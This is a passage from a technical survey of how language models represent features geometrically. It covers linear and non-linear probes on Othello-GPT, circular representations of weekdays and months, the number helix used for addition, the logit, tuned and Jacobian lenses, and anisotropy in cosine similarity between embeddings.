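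In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model but labelled discs "mine" (the player to move) or "yours" (the opponent) instead of black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly, with the extraction points numbered as in their paper.

| Extraction point | Colours, linear probe | Colours, non-linear probe | "Mine" and "yours", linear probe |
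|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

Lee and colleagues cite accuracies of 62% to 75% for the linear probe on black and white, but the error rates in the original paper correspond to 77% to 80%. The layer numbering also seems to differ between the three columns. Point 0 should be the input embedding, which depends only on the latest move. Nanda and colleagues report that a probe there can tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time, so it couldn't reach 90.9% on three classes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours" in a separately trained Othello model, starting with 90.8% at the first layer. The figures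 in the last column therefore probably come from one layer later than their numbering suggests.

### Why the new labels work

Suppose the hidden state contains two numbers for an occupied square. The number s is 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The number t is 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is.

| Player to move | Disc | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|
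| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |

A linear probe computes w₁s + w₂t + b. Its scores for the two rows with black discs add up to 2b, as do those for the two rows with white discs, so the scores can't be positive for both black discs and negative for both white ones. A non-linear probe can multiply s by t, which gives 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can compute the label "mine" from s alone.

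Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects that the original non-linear probe combined two linear features in this way. He found that a linear probe for colour works almost perfectly when fitted only to positions where the same player is to move. It also works reasonably well on the other player's turns if its output is flipped.

The new labels also suit the game better because the rules are the same for both sides, so a model that represents "mine" and "yours" needs only one set of rules for legal moves. Nanda got the first clue from a neuron in layer 5. On odd moves it responded to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2, and on even moves to the opposite colours. Described with the new labels, the pattern is the same on every move.

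Changing the labels after a probe has failed may seem like cheating, and Nanda and colleagues concede that what counts as a natural feature can be subjective. A neuron that held the square of the distance between two objects could be called a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of the squared distance used in Newton's law of gravitation. In this case, however, Chris Olah had predicted before the result that the non-linear probe was computing its answer from linear features, while Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, had expected a genuinely non-linear representation.

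Steering gives better evidence for the new labels. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If N moves were legal, they took the model's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

| Average number of errors | Flipping a disc | Erasing a disc |
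|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Editing with the non-linear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear probe's vector | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The model does not rely only on the board to find legal moves. Late in the game, it often computes the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because most empty squares are legal by then. The same steering still worked in late positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

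### Features that need more than one direction

Changing the labels fixed the problem in Othello because the feature already had a direction. Weekdays are harder to fit to a line because the week repeats. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature with several coordinates is more than a combination of simpler ones.

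They call a feature f reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, so that

p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b).

Alternatively, the data may form two separate groups, with b equal to zero throughout one of them. Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as a possible example of independent parts. A feature for dog breeds with a separate direction for each breed is an example of separate groups, because a dog of one breed has a zero for all the others. A feature is irreducible if no combination of rotation and shift splits it in either way.

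A full circle is irreducible because its coordinates are never independent (fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other) and no straight line contains more than two of its points. Seven isolated points on a circle are a borderline case, since a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data, which would make them reducible under the strict definition. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility with two scores. The first is the smallest amount of information that a and b share under any rotation, which should be high for an irreducible feature. The second is the largest fraction of points within a narrow band around a line, which should be low.

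Engels and colleagues looked for candidates using sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. An autoencoder could represent a circle with two dictionary vectors, but most points would need both, and training penalizes using many vectors at once, so it is likely to learn many similar vectors around the circle instead. The researchers grouped dictionary vectors with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time and plotted the results.

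In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this produced circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the correct order. Among 1,000 groups ranked by the two scores, these three came 9th, 15th and 28th. Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, also had circles for weekdays and months. The circles usually appear in the second and third axes of variation, because the first measures how strongly the feature is active. That strength sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

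### A week on a circle

Number the days from 0 for Sunday to 6 for Saturday and place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

The last column of the table gives the dot product of each day with Monday's vector.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Score for Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Monday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Wednesday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
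| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| Friday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.90 |
| Saturday | 0.62 | −0.78 | −0.22 |

No single direction keeps all neighbouring days next to each other. The week has seven neighbouring pairs, including the pair Saturday and Sunday, but seven points on a line form only six. The first coordinate, for example, gives Monday and Saturday the same value. With both coordinates, every day has its own position and the correct neighbours.

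The step from one day to the next can't be a constant offset either, however many dimensions the model uses. Seven such steps lead back to the starting point, so they add up to zero. If they were all the same vector, that vector would be zero and all the days would have the same embedding.

Yet a linear probe can identify each day. Only Monday scores above 0.8 in the last column, and the same kind of test works for the other six days. Moving forward by a fixed number of days is also a linear map, because it rotates the plane by a fixed angle. A researcher who only tested whether a probe can recognize Monday would see nothing unusual.

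### Calculating with the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and similar ones for months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so having a circular representation isn't enough for a model to calculate with it.

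In the two larger models, they reduced the hidden states at the day or month token to five main axes of variation and fitted a linear map from these to points on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they set the two circle coordinates to Thursday's position and replaced the rest of the hidden state with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as substituting the entire hidden state from a Thursday prompt.

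The fitted circle alone would be weak evidence for weekdays, since a linear map with five inputs has a lot of freedom when fitting only seven targets. But the circle also appears without labels, along the two largest axes of variation in many layers. In layer 8 of Mistral, the autoencoder's plane was nearly as effective as the fitted circle for changing the answer. In layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked, while the fitted circle had almost no effect.

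Engels and colleagues also moved the hidden state to points inside and outside the circle. In layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended on the angle, as one would expect if the model uses the two coordinates like a dial. In layer 30, the hidden state for "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and the one for "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday, so the positions between the days also have meaning.

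### The number helix

Numbers have an order that never starts over, but their last digits repeat every ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the hidden state of a number a as

h(a) = C·B(a), with B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …),

where C is a matrix and T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, the points would form a helix, a curve that winds around a circle while moving steadily forward. With four, B(a) has nine entries, one for the steady increase and two for each circle. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out when they analysed GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers up to 360. They chose 100 partly because we count in tens.

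The circles allow addition by rotation. To add 27 and 38 on the circle with period 10, the model would turn by 7 × 36° = 252° and then by 8 × 36° = 288°. The total is 540°, or 180° after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 65. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2° and 136.8°, and their sum, 234°, is the position of 65. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use several circles because a small error on a single number line would often give the wrong answer.

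To test the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a problem such as a + b with the wrong first number, then replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix's value for the correct number. The table shows how much this raised the score of the correct answer at the best layer. For comparison, they also inserted the full hidden state, the hidden state reduced to its nine main axes of variation, or a polynomial fit with nine terms.

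| Task | Full hidden state | Main axes | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix worked better than the main axes, which are chosen to capture as much variation as possible. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything. The weaker results for division, multiplication and the equation suggest that the hidden states also contain other information about numbers.

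In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices of a and b to the last token. Feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and blocks 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. A helix already fits the output of layer 0, the first layer, but Lee and colleagues list it under the final layer and cite it as evidence that non-linear structure is most common at the end of a network.

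Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a)·cos(b) − sin(a)·sin(b),

which multiply one input by the other. No linear map of the two helices can do this, so even if a linear probe can read both numbers, the addition itself needs a non-linear operation. Their evidence is also limited to numbers that are single tokens. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into digits and must use additional steps.

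A helix in a hidden state may reflect only the tokens' positions, not the content of the text. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) shows a helix in GPT-2's position vectors, which the model adds to its input embeddings to mark each token's place in the sequence.

### Do circles refute the hypothesis?

Lee and colleagues count the circles and the helix as counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. They are right if that form requires every feature to be a single direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark also present their helix as evidence against the strongest form.

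Engels and colleagues take a more moderate position. Their paper was originally called *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and they added "One-Dimensionally" after a debate about what the title meant. They now distinguish the claim that each feature lies along a line from the claim that a hidden state is a sum of a few active features. Only the former conflicts with their circles. They keep the latter and write the hidden state as

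h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where fᵢ can have several coordinates and the matrix Vᵢ places them in a subspace of the hidden state. Different subspaces should be nearly at right angles. A circle fits this version, since it lies in a plane and a linear map can read both of its coordinates.

The broader version needs a limit on the number of dimensions, because any set of vectors lies in some flat subspace. Seven weekday vectors can't vary in more than six dimensions, so finding them in a small subspace proves little. The circle is informative because two dimensions are enough to change the model's answers. The number helix is a stronger result, since vectors for a hundred numbers could vary in 99 dimensions, but nine coordinates recover most of the effect on addition.

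Engels and colleagues found few such features that they could interpret, and they do not know whether others are rare, have more than two dimensions or were missed by their method. Their definition of irreducibility is purely statistical, so a feature can satisfy it even if the model never uses its coordinates together.

### Distances along a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a theory of curved representations. It assumes that the cosine similarity of two representations falls as their feature values move apart, at least for nearby values. Suppose that all vectors have length one and that two values at distance d have cosine similarity g(d²), with g(0) = 1. Then

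‖h(x) − h(y)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)·d²

for small d. A small change in the feature therefore moves the hidden state by a proportional distance, with the factor √(−2g′(0)). Adding up many small steps gives the theory's main result, that the shortest path along the curve has the same length as the shortest path between the feature values, apart from this factor.

On the weekday circle, the distance along the curve is 2π/7, or about 0.90, per day. From Sunday to Wednesday it is 2.69, three times the distance for one day, but the straight-line distance is only 1.95. Cosine similarity and straight-line distance can therefore be misleading for values that are far apart, even if they work well for close ones.

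The earlier argument from word co-occurrence explains why months might form a circle, while this theory describes what distances on the circle mean. The theory's assumption about cosine similarity still has to be checked for each feature.

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) found curved representations in a task without an obvious cycle. Claude 3.5 Haiku can infer where the next line break belongs in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. The model represents this count along a curve, which attention heads twist to estimate how much room is left. A linear boundary then separates the resulting vectors for "break the line" from those for "continue".

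### Steering along the curve

The mean difference between Sunday and Wednesday points straight across the circle. Adding half of it to Sunday's vector gives (0.05, 0.22), which lies between Monday and Tuesday in angle but at less than a quarter of the usual distance from the centre. No day has a hidden state there, so later layers may not handle it normally. Rotating Sunday's vector instead takes it through Monday and Tuesday at full length.

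Sarfati and colleagues tested this difference in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026). They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After several hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread. Lists with different means but the same spread produced layer 15 hidden states that lay along a curve.

They then tried to change the predicted mean without changing the spread. Moving the hidden state in a straight line, by adding the difference between the hidden states for two means, shifted the mean but also widened the spread. Moving it along the curve through the average hidden states for the intermediate means shifted the mean and kept the spread roughly constant over a substantial range. An independent reproduction found the same result.

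The test used a small model and an artificial task in which the researchers knew the correct curve. Features such as honesty have no agreed scale for collecting intermediate values, so finding a curve to follow is much harder.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the effects of mean and spread add up. Starting from one combination of the two, they added the shift along the curve for the mean to the shift along the curve for the spread. The sum matched the actual hidden states near the starting point but was less accurate when both values changed a lot. In this case, even a weighted sum that allows curved features is only a local approximation, unless mean and spread are treated as a single feature.

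## How embeddings change from layer to layer

Most of the directions described so far come from a single layer, often the one where the probe or the edit worked best. The same vector may still represent the same thing in later layers. One reason to expect this is that the residual stream is a running sum, so a vector that one layer adds stays in it, in the same coordinates, unless a later layer cancels it.

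A truth direction found in one layer may not hold in later layers. In Llama 2 13B, the directions for statements about cities and for negated statements about cities were opposite in earlier layers and aligned in later ones, so at least one of them must have turned between those layers.

### Why consecutive layers look linear

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024), Razzhigaev and colleagues measured how well a linear map predicts the hidden states after one layer from those after the layer before. The matrix X has one row for each token's hidden state after the first of the two layers, and Y has the same tokens after the second. They subtract the average row from each matrix, scale both matrices to a total length of one and compute

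1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²,

where the minimum is over all matrices A. The score is 1 if some linear map turns X into Y exactly. They call it a Procrustes similarity, although A can be any matrix and not only a rotation. Decoder models such as GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM scored about 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the residual connection, so that Y contained only what the layer had added, the score dropped. They attribute this to the small size of the layers' outputs.

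A layer can score about 0.99 even if no linear map can predict anything about the vector it adds to the hidden state. Suppose that, after subtracting the averages, the hidden state has length 10 and the layer adds a vector of length 1. If A is the identity matrix, which predicts that the layer does nothing, the squared error is 1. That is 1% of the input's squared length of 100, so the score is about 0.99. A near-perfect score therefore mainly shows that a single layer changes the hidden state very little. The lower score without the residual connection is the better measure of how linear the layer's own computation is.

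Small changes also add up. If an embedding starts with length 10 and each of 32 layers adds a vector of length 1, the additions have a combined length of 5.7 if they are all at right angles to each other and 32 if they all point the same way. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed some of the most linear layers, or replaced them with linear maps, without much effect on the loss. But this doesn't mean that one linear map could replace many consecutive layers.

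A test by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, shows how non-linear such a stretch can be. They studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered its layers by percentage of depth. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the input embedding of a country name with the mixture

(1 − α)·e(B) + α·e(A)

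of the embeddings of two countries. At each layer, they measured how far the hidden state had moved from the one for pure B to the one for pure A. If the layers were linear, this share would equal α throughout. In early layers it roughly did. From about 38% of the depth, the hidden state stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold value of α. Mixed embeddings never occur in normal text, so the switch may be less abrupt there, but a high score between neighbouring layers clearly doesn't rule out this kind of behaviour.

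### Three lenses

Researchers also compare layers by translating each hidden state into scores for output tokens, a translation they call a lens. In the table, h is the residual stream after some middle layer, U is the output table, and norm is the final normalization.

| Lens | Formula | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(U·norm(h)) | The middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one |
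| Tuned lens | softmax(U·norm(Ah + b)) | Whatever predicts the final output is what the hidden state contains |
| Jacobian lens | softmax(U·norm(Jh)) | An average linear map can stand in for all the remaining layers |

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, has no parameters to fit. It treats the hidden state as the final layer's output, which is reasonable near the end of the network but less so in early layers.

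Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. For each layer, they fit a matrix A and a vector b so that the lens's token probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. The linear translators that Lopardo and colleagues used to compare tied and untied models work the same way. Because the fit can use any feature that correlates with the output, a tuned lens can predict the answer from early features before the model has computed it.

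The Jacobian lens uses derivatives instead. Hernandez and colleagues had averaged Jacobians to get a map for one relation, such as the one from musicians to instruments. Gurnee and colleagues average them over ordinary text to get one map per layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t).

The average runs over token positions t, every position t′ from t onward, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. Because it includes later positions, the lens also picks up words that the hidden state makes more likely later in the text. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the derivatives stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

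Suppose the output table has the row (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "Mars", but a middle layer stores "red" as (0, 1) and "Mars" as (1, 0), and the remaining layers swap the two coordinates. For the hidden state (3, 1), the logit lens scores "red" at 3 and "Mars" at 1. The Jacobian lens first swaps the coordinates to get (1, 3), so it ranks "Mars" first. If the model is answering a question about the colour of Mars, a tuned lens may already rank "red" first, because that is what the model will output.

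The Jacobian lens also gives each token y its own direction at each layer,

v(y) = Jᵀu(y),

where u(y) is the token's output row. In the example, the direction for "Mars" is (1, 0) in the middle layer and (0, 1) at the output, so one word can have different directions at different depths.

### What the Jacobian lens finds

One question required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens ranked "color" first in the early middle layers, then "Mars" and finally "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but before 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onward. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six kinds of prompts for which they knew the intermediate step, and the Jacobian lens ranked that step highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on questions like the one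 about Mars, and they still consider the logit lens very useful. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the next token, was the best of the three at doing so, and the Jacobian lens was the worst.

Researchers compared the arrangement of the token directions between every pair of layers using centered kernel alignment, a score of how far two sets of vectors agree on which items are similar. The layers formed three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a few final layers. Within the middle block, words that have similar directions at one layer tend to have similar directions at the others. But the score ignores rotation, so the vector for "Mars" itself could still change between these layers.

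The logit lens gives each token the same direction at every layer, so comparing the Jacobian lens with it shows more clearly how a token's direction changes. In the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens directions were nearly perpendicular to the logit lens directions. The average cosine similarity between them rose to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% of the depth, and approached 1 in the last few layers. A token's direction therefore changes substantially even within the middle block.

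The token directions account for little of the hidden state. There are more tokens than coordinates, so together the directions could reproduce any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allowed only a few at a time, with positive weights. Typically, about 25 were active beyond what random directions would produce, and they explained at most 10% of the variance.

Jacobian lens directions affect the output much more than their small share of the variance suggests. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues split each item's vector into a combination of 16 Jacobian lens directions, which carried only 6% to 7% of its variance, and a remainder. They then used each part separately, at the same strength, to swap the chosen item for another. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with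 the first part and in 5% with the remainder. It did so in 88% of trials when they used the Jacobian lens directions themselves.

This test favours the lens, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words and the task is to output a word. Questions with an intermediate step are more convincing, since the model does not output the word being swapped. Swapping one intermediate for another along the Jacobian lens directions changed the final answer to match more often than swapping along the other lenses' directions did. On two-step questions, removing the other lenses' directions still had about half as much effect on the output as removing those of the Jacobian lens, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is too harsh in describing the other lenses as largely useless for interventions.

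Removing the ten strongest Jacobian lens directions at every position, across most of the middle layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected multiple-choice tests. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to a theory of the human brain in which a small "global workspace" shares information between many processes. However, the lens has directions only for concepts that are single tokens, and some of its readings make no sense to humans.

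### What averaging keeps and discards

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens relies on an average Jacobian that may not resemble any of the individual ones. If moving along a direction raises a word's score by 2 in one context and lowers it by 2 in another, the average effect is zero, even though the model uses the direction in both.

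For a direction v of length one, they show that

‖Jv‖ = a · r · c.

Here a is the average size of the response in the final hidden state, r measures how closely the responses at different later positions agree, and c measures how closely the responses in different contexts agree. Both r and c lie between 0 and 1. If v produces the response (2, 0) in one context and (0, 2) in another, the average size is 2, but the average response is (1, 1), which has length 1.41, so c is 1.41/2, or about 0.71. The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are strong, last over many tokens and are similar in every context. A document's topic is a plausible example, but a word's part of speech changes too quickly to have such a lasting effect.

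None of the three factors depends on how much the hidden states vary along v. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 but no effect on the later layers' output, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and is amplified by the later layers. The lens picks out the second coordinate, which accounts for 1/101 of the variance. The method can therefore find a small share of variance with a large effect even in very simple systems, so this result is weak evidence for a workspace.

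Ostrow and colleagues also reject the interpretation of the Jacobian lens as an approximate least-squares fit from middle to final hidden states. That interpretation relies on a form of Stein's lemma that assumes normally distributed data, but real hidden states contain a few extremely large values. If the interpretation held, the Jacobian lens would be much more like a tuned lens than it appears.

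Angles between Jacobian lens directions need the same caution as angles in the output table. Murphy and Brostow (2026), who compare these directions across models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, note that the same argument applies at a middle layer because later layers can undo an invertible change of coordinates.

### How long the input token stays readable

The first hidden state is a row of the input table, so the token's identity is easy to read from it. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that this information does not fade steadily as the layers build up the word's meaning in context. They studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce text embeddings.

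At each layer, a linear map Wh + b was fitted from a token's hidden state h to the space of the input table, and the token whose input row had the highest cosine similarity to the result was chosen. Accuracy was very high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

The recovery shows that information can remain in the hidden states even when a linear probe reads it poorly. In a decoder, a token's later hidden states depend only on the middle-layer states at its own position and earlier ones. The earlier positions can at most indicate which token is likely to come next, so the rest of the information that becomes readable again must have passed through the token's own middle-layer state in a form that the linear probe could not read as well.

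Token identity can become harder to read from the embeddings without sentence meaning becoming easier to read. Rizwan and colleagues compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared many of its words but had a different meaning. A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. With mean pooling, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers, where token identity was also hardest to read, and recovered in later layers. The dip also appeared in several other tests of sentence meaning.

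### Final-layer theory and middle-layer evidence

The theories that explain linear structure through the softmax formula apply to the last hidden state, but most of the best experimental results come from the middle layers. In the studies that Lee and colleagues review, probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Probes and steering for political perspective also work best in the middle layers. In a 28-layer model, the fifteenth layer was best for a group of features that included truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy.

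Some of the gap may come from how researchers choose layers. If all 28 layers were equally good and only noise separated them, the last one would score highest in only one study out of 28 on average. The final normalization can also make the last layer look different. Not every feature declines. The accuracy of probes for places and dates levelled off halfway through Llama 2, and in the Othello model the best layer beat the last one by only 0.1 percentage points. But the declines for sentiment span several layers, so neither noise nor the final normalization is likely to explain them.

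The rise in probe performance from the early to the middle layers is easier to explain than the later decline, since a model has to combine several tokens before it can represent the truth of a sentence or the sport of a named athlete. In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) found a sign of this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They linked each token to the earlier token with the most similar hidden state, then measured the share of connected four-token groups that were unbroken stretches of text. This share was highest in the middle layers and fell when they shuffled the words, so the models seem to group neighbouring tokens into units there. This does not explain why probes get worse in later layers.

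The most plausible explanation for the decline is that the last layers prepare the next token and drop information that isn't needed to predict it. The theory predicts linear structure for contrasts between possible next tokens, such as "king" and "queen", but the sentiment of a whole review may have little effect on the next word. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "orange" over a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the last few.

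This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Jacobian lens becomes the model's own output step at the end of the network. It therefore shows the next token there whether or not the hidden state still contains anything about fruit. Hernandez and colleagues' map from athletes to sports is a better test, because it failed in GPT-J's later layers except when the sport itself was the next token.

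Another reason steering works better in the middle layers is that a change there can still influence later layers and, through attention, later positions. After the last layer, no attention block remains, so a change to a hidden state can affect only the next-token prediction at that position. The feed-forward blocks in the middle of Sonnet 4.5 also respond about ten times as strongly to Jacobian lens directions as to random ones, and this ratio shrinks again in the last layers. These findings don't explain why probes are more accurate in the middle layers, because a probe's accuracy doesn't depend on the model's later computation.

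Skean and colleagues proposed in 2025 that middle layers give better embeddings because they compress the text, so that its hidden states vary in fewer directions. Rizwan and colleagues also found this compression, but the most compressed embeddings, at 40% to 60% of the depth, did poorly on tests of meaning. Scores improved only once the hidden states had begun to spread out again. In one model that lets every token attend to every other, scores dipped similarly without much change in compression. These tests concern the similarity and classification of whole texts, so they don't show what happens to a direction for truth or sentiment. But they make compression unlikely as a general explanation for why middle layers give better embeddings. Lee and colleagues add that even a good explanation of why middle layers are more useful would not explain why their structure is linear.

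## Why unrelated embeddings can look similar

Researchers often compare embeddings using cosine similarity. In many models, the hidden states of two unrelated words have a cosine well above 0 because hidden states cluster around a common direction, a property called anisotropy. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates, by contrast, are nearly at right angles, so their cosine is close to 0.

### Random words as a baseline

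*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compares how much a word's vector changes with its context in BERT, GPT-2, and ELMo, a recurrent model with two hidden layers. For each layer, Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 random word occurrences from different sentences and averaged the cosine similarity between their vectors. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0.

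Only ELMo's input layer came close to that. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. Upper layers were also generally more anisotropic in the other two models, although BERT's second-to-last layer had a much higher average than its last.

Ethayarajh then measured self-similarity, the average cosine between vectors of the same word in different sentences. A self-similarity of 0.95 is low if random words average 0.99, so he subtracted each layer's random-word average. The adjusted score fell towards the upper layers of all three models and was lowest in GPT-2. He concluded that upper layers produce more context-specific vectors.

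Subtracting the baseline still leaves the layers on different scales. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the adjusted score can't exceed 1 minus the baseline. If the average cosine between random words is 0.99, even a word whose vector never changed would score only 0.01. GPT-2's last layer was therefore bound to look almost entirely context-specific.

Another conclusion was that, after a similar adjustment, a single fixed vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors. For GPT-2, the unadjusted figure was about 30% in most layers. But if a word's vectors have equal lengths and an average cosine of 0.6, one direction must account for at least about 60% of their total squared length. The 30% figure therefore probably describes variation around the word's average vector, and is a poor guide to how well that average could replace the individual vectors.

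### A few coordinates dominate the cosine

The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖·‖v‖).

Take two independent vectors with 1,000 coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their squared lengths are about 1,000, and their cosine is close to 0. Now give both an extra coordinate of 100. This adds 10,000 to the dot product and to each squared length, so

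cos ≈ 10,000 / (10,000 + 1,000) ≈ 0.91.

The other 1,000 coordinates are as unrelated as before. If the extra coordinate is the same for every vector, we can still rank pairs by similarity. For two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 in their ordinary coordinates, the extra coordinate raises it to 10,500/11,000, or about 0.95, which is still higher than the 0.91 for an unrelated pair. But the ranking can be wrong if the extra coordinate is 100 for some vectors and −100 for others. Two unrelated vectors with the same sign then have a cosine of 0.91, while the related pair has a cosine of −0.86 if their signs differ.

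Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found both kinds of coordinate in real models. They calculated how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine of 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. Then they removed the largest contributors and measured how much of the variation in cosine between pairs the remaining coordinates explained. RoBERTa and XLNet are transformers from 2019, while Word2Vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector.

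| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained without it | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 100% | 99% |
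| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 99% | 95% |

GPT-2's largest coordinate acts mostly as a constant in the cosine similarity between embeddings. It produces three quarters of the average similarity, but the differences between pairs depend more on the next two coordinates. In BERT, a single coordinate is responsible for both the average and the differences. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analyses with and without the dominant coordinates and got very different results.

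The dominant coordinates respond mainly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens at the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with one another, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Removing these coordinates from the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predicted probabilities. In BERT, there was a smaller mismatch between their effect on cosine similarity and their effect on the output.

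### Massive activations at particular tokens

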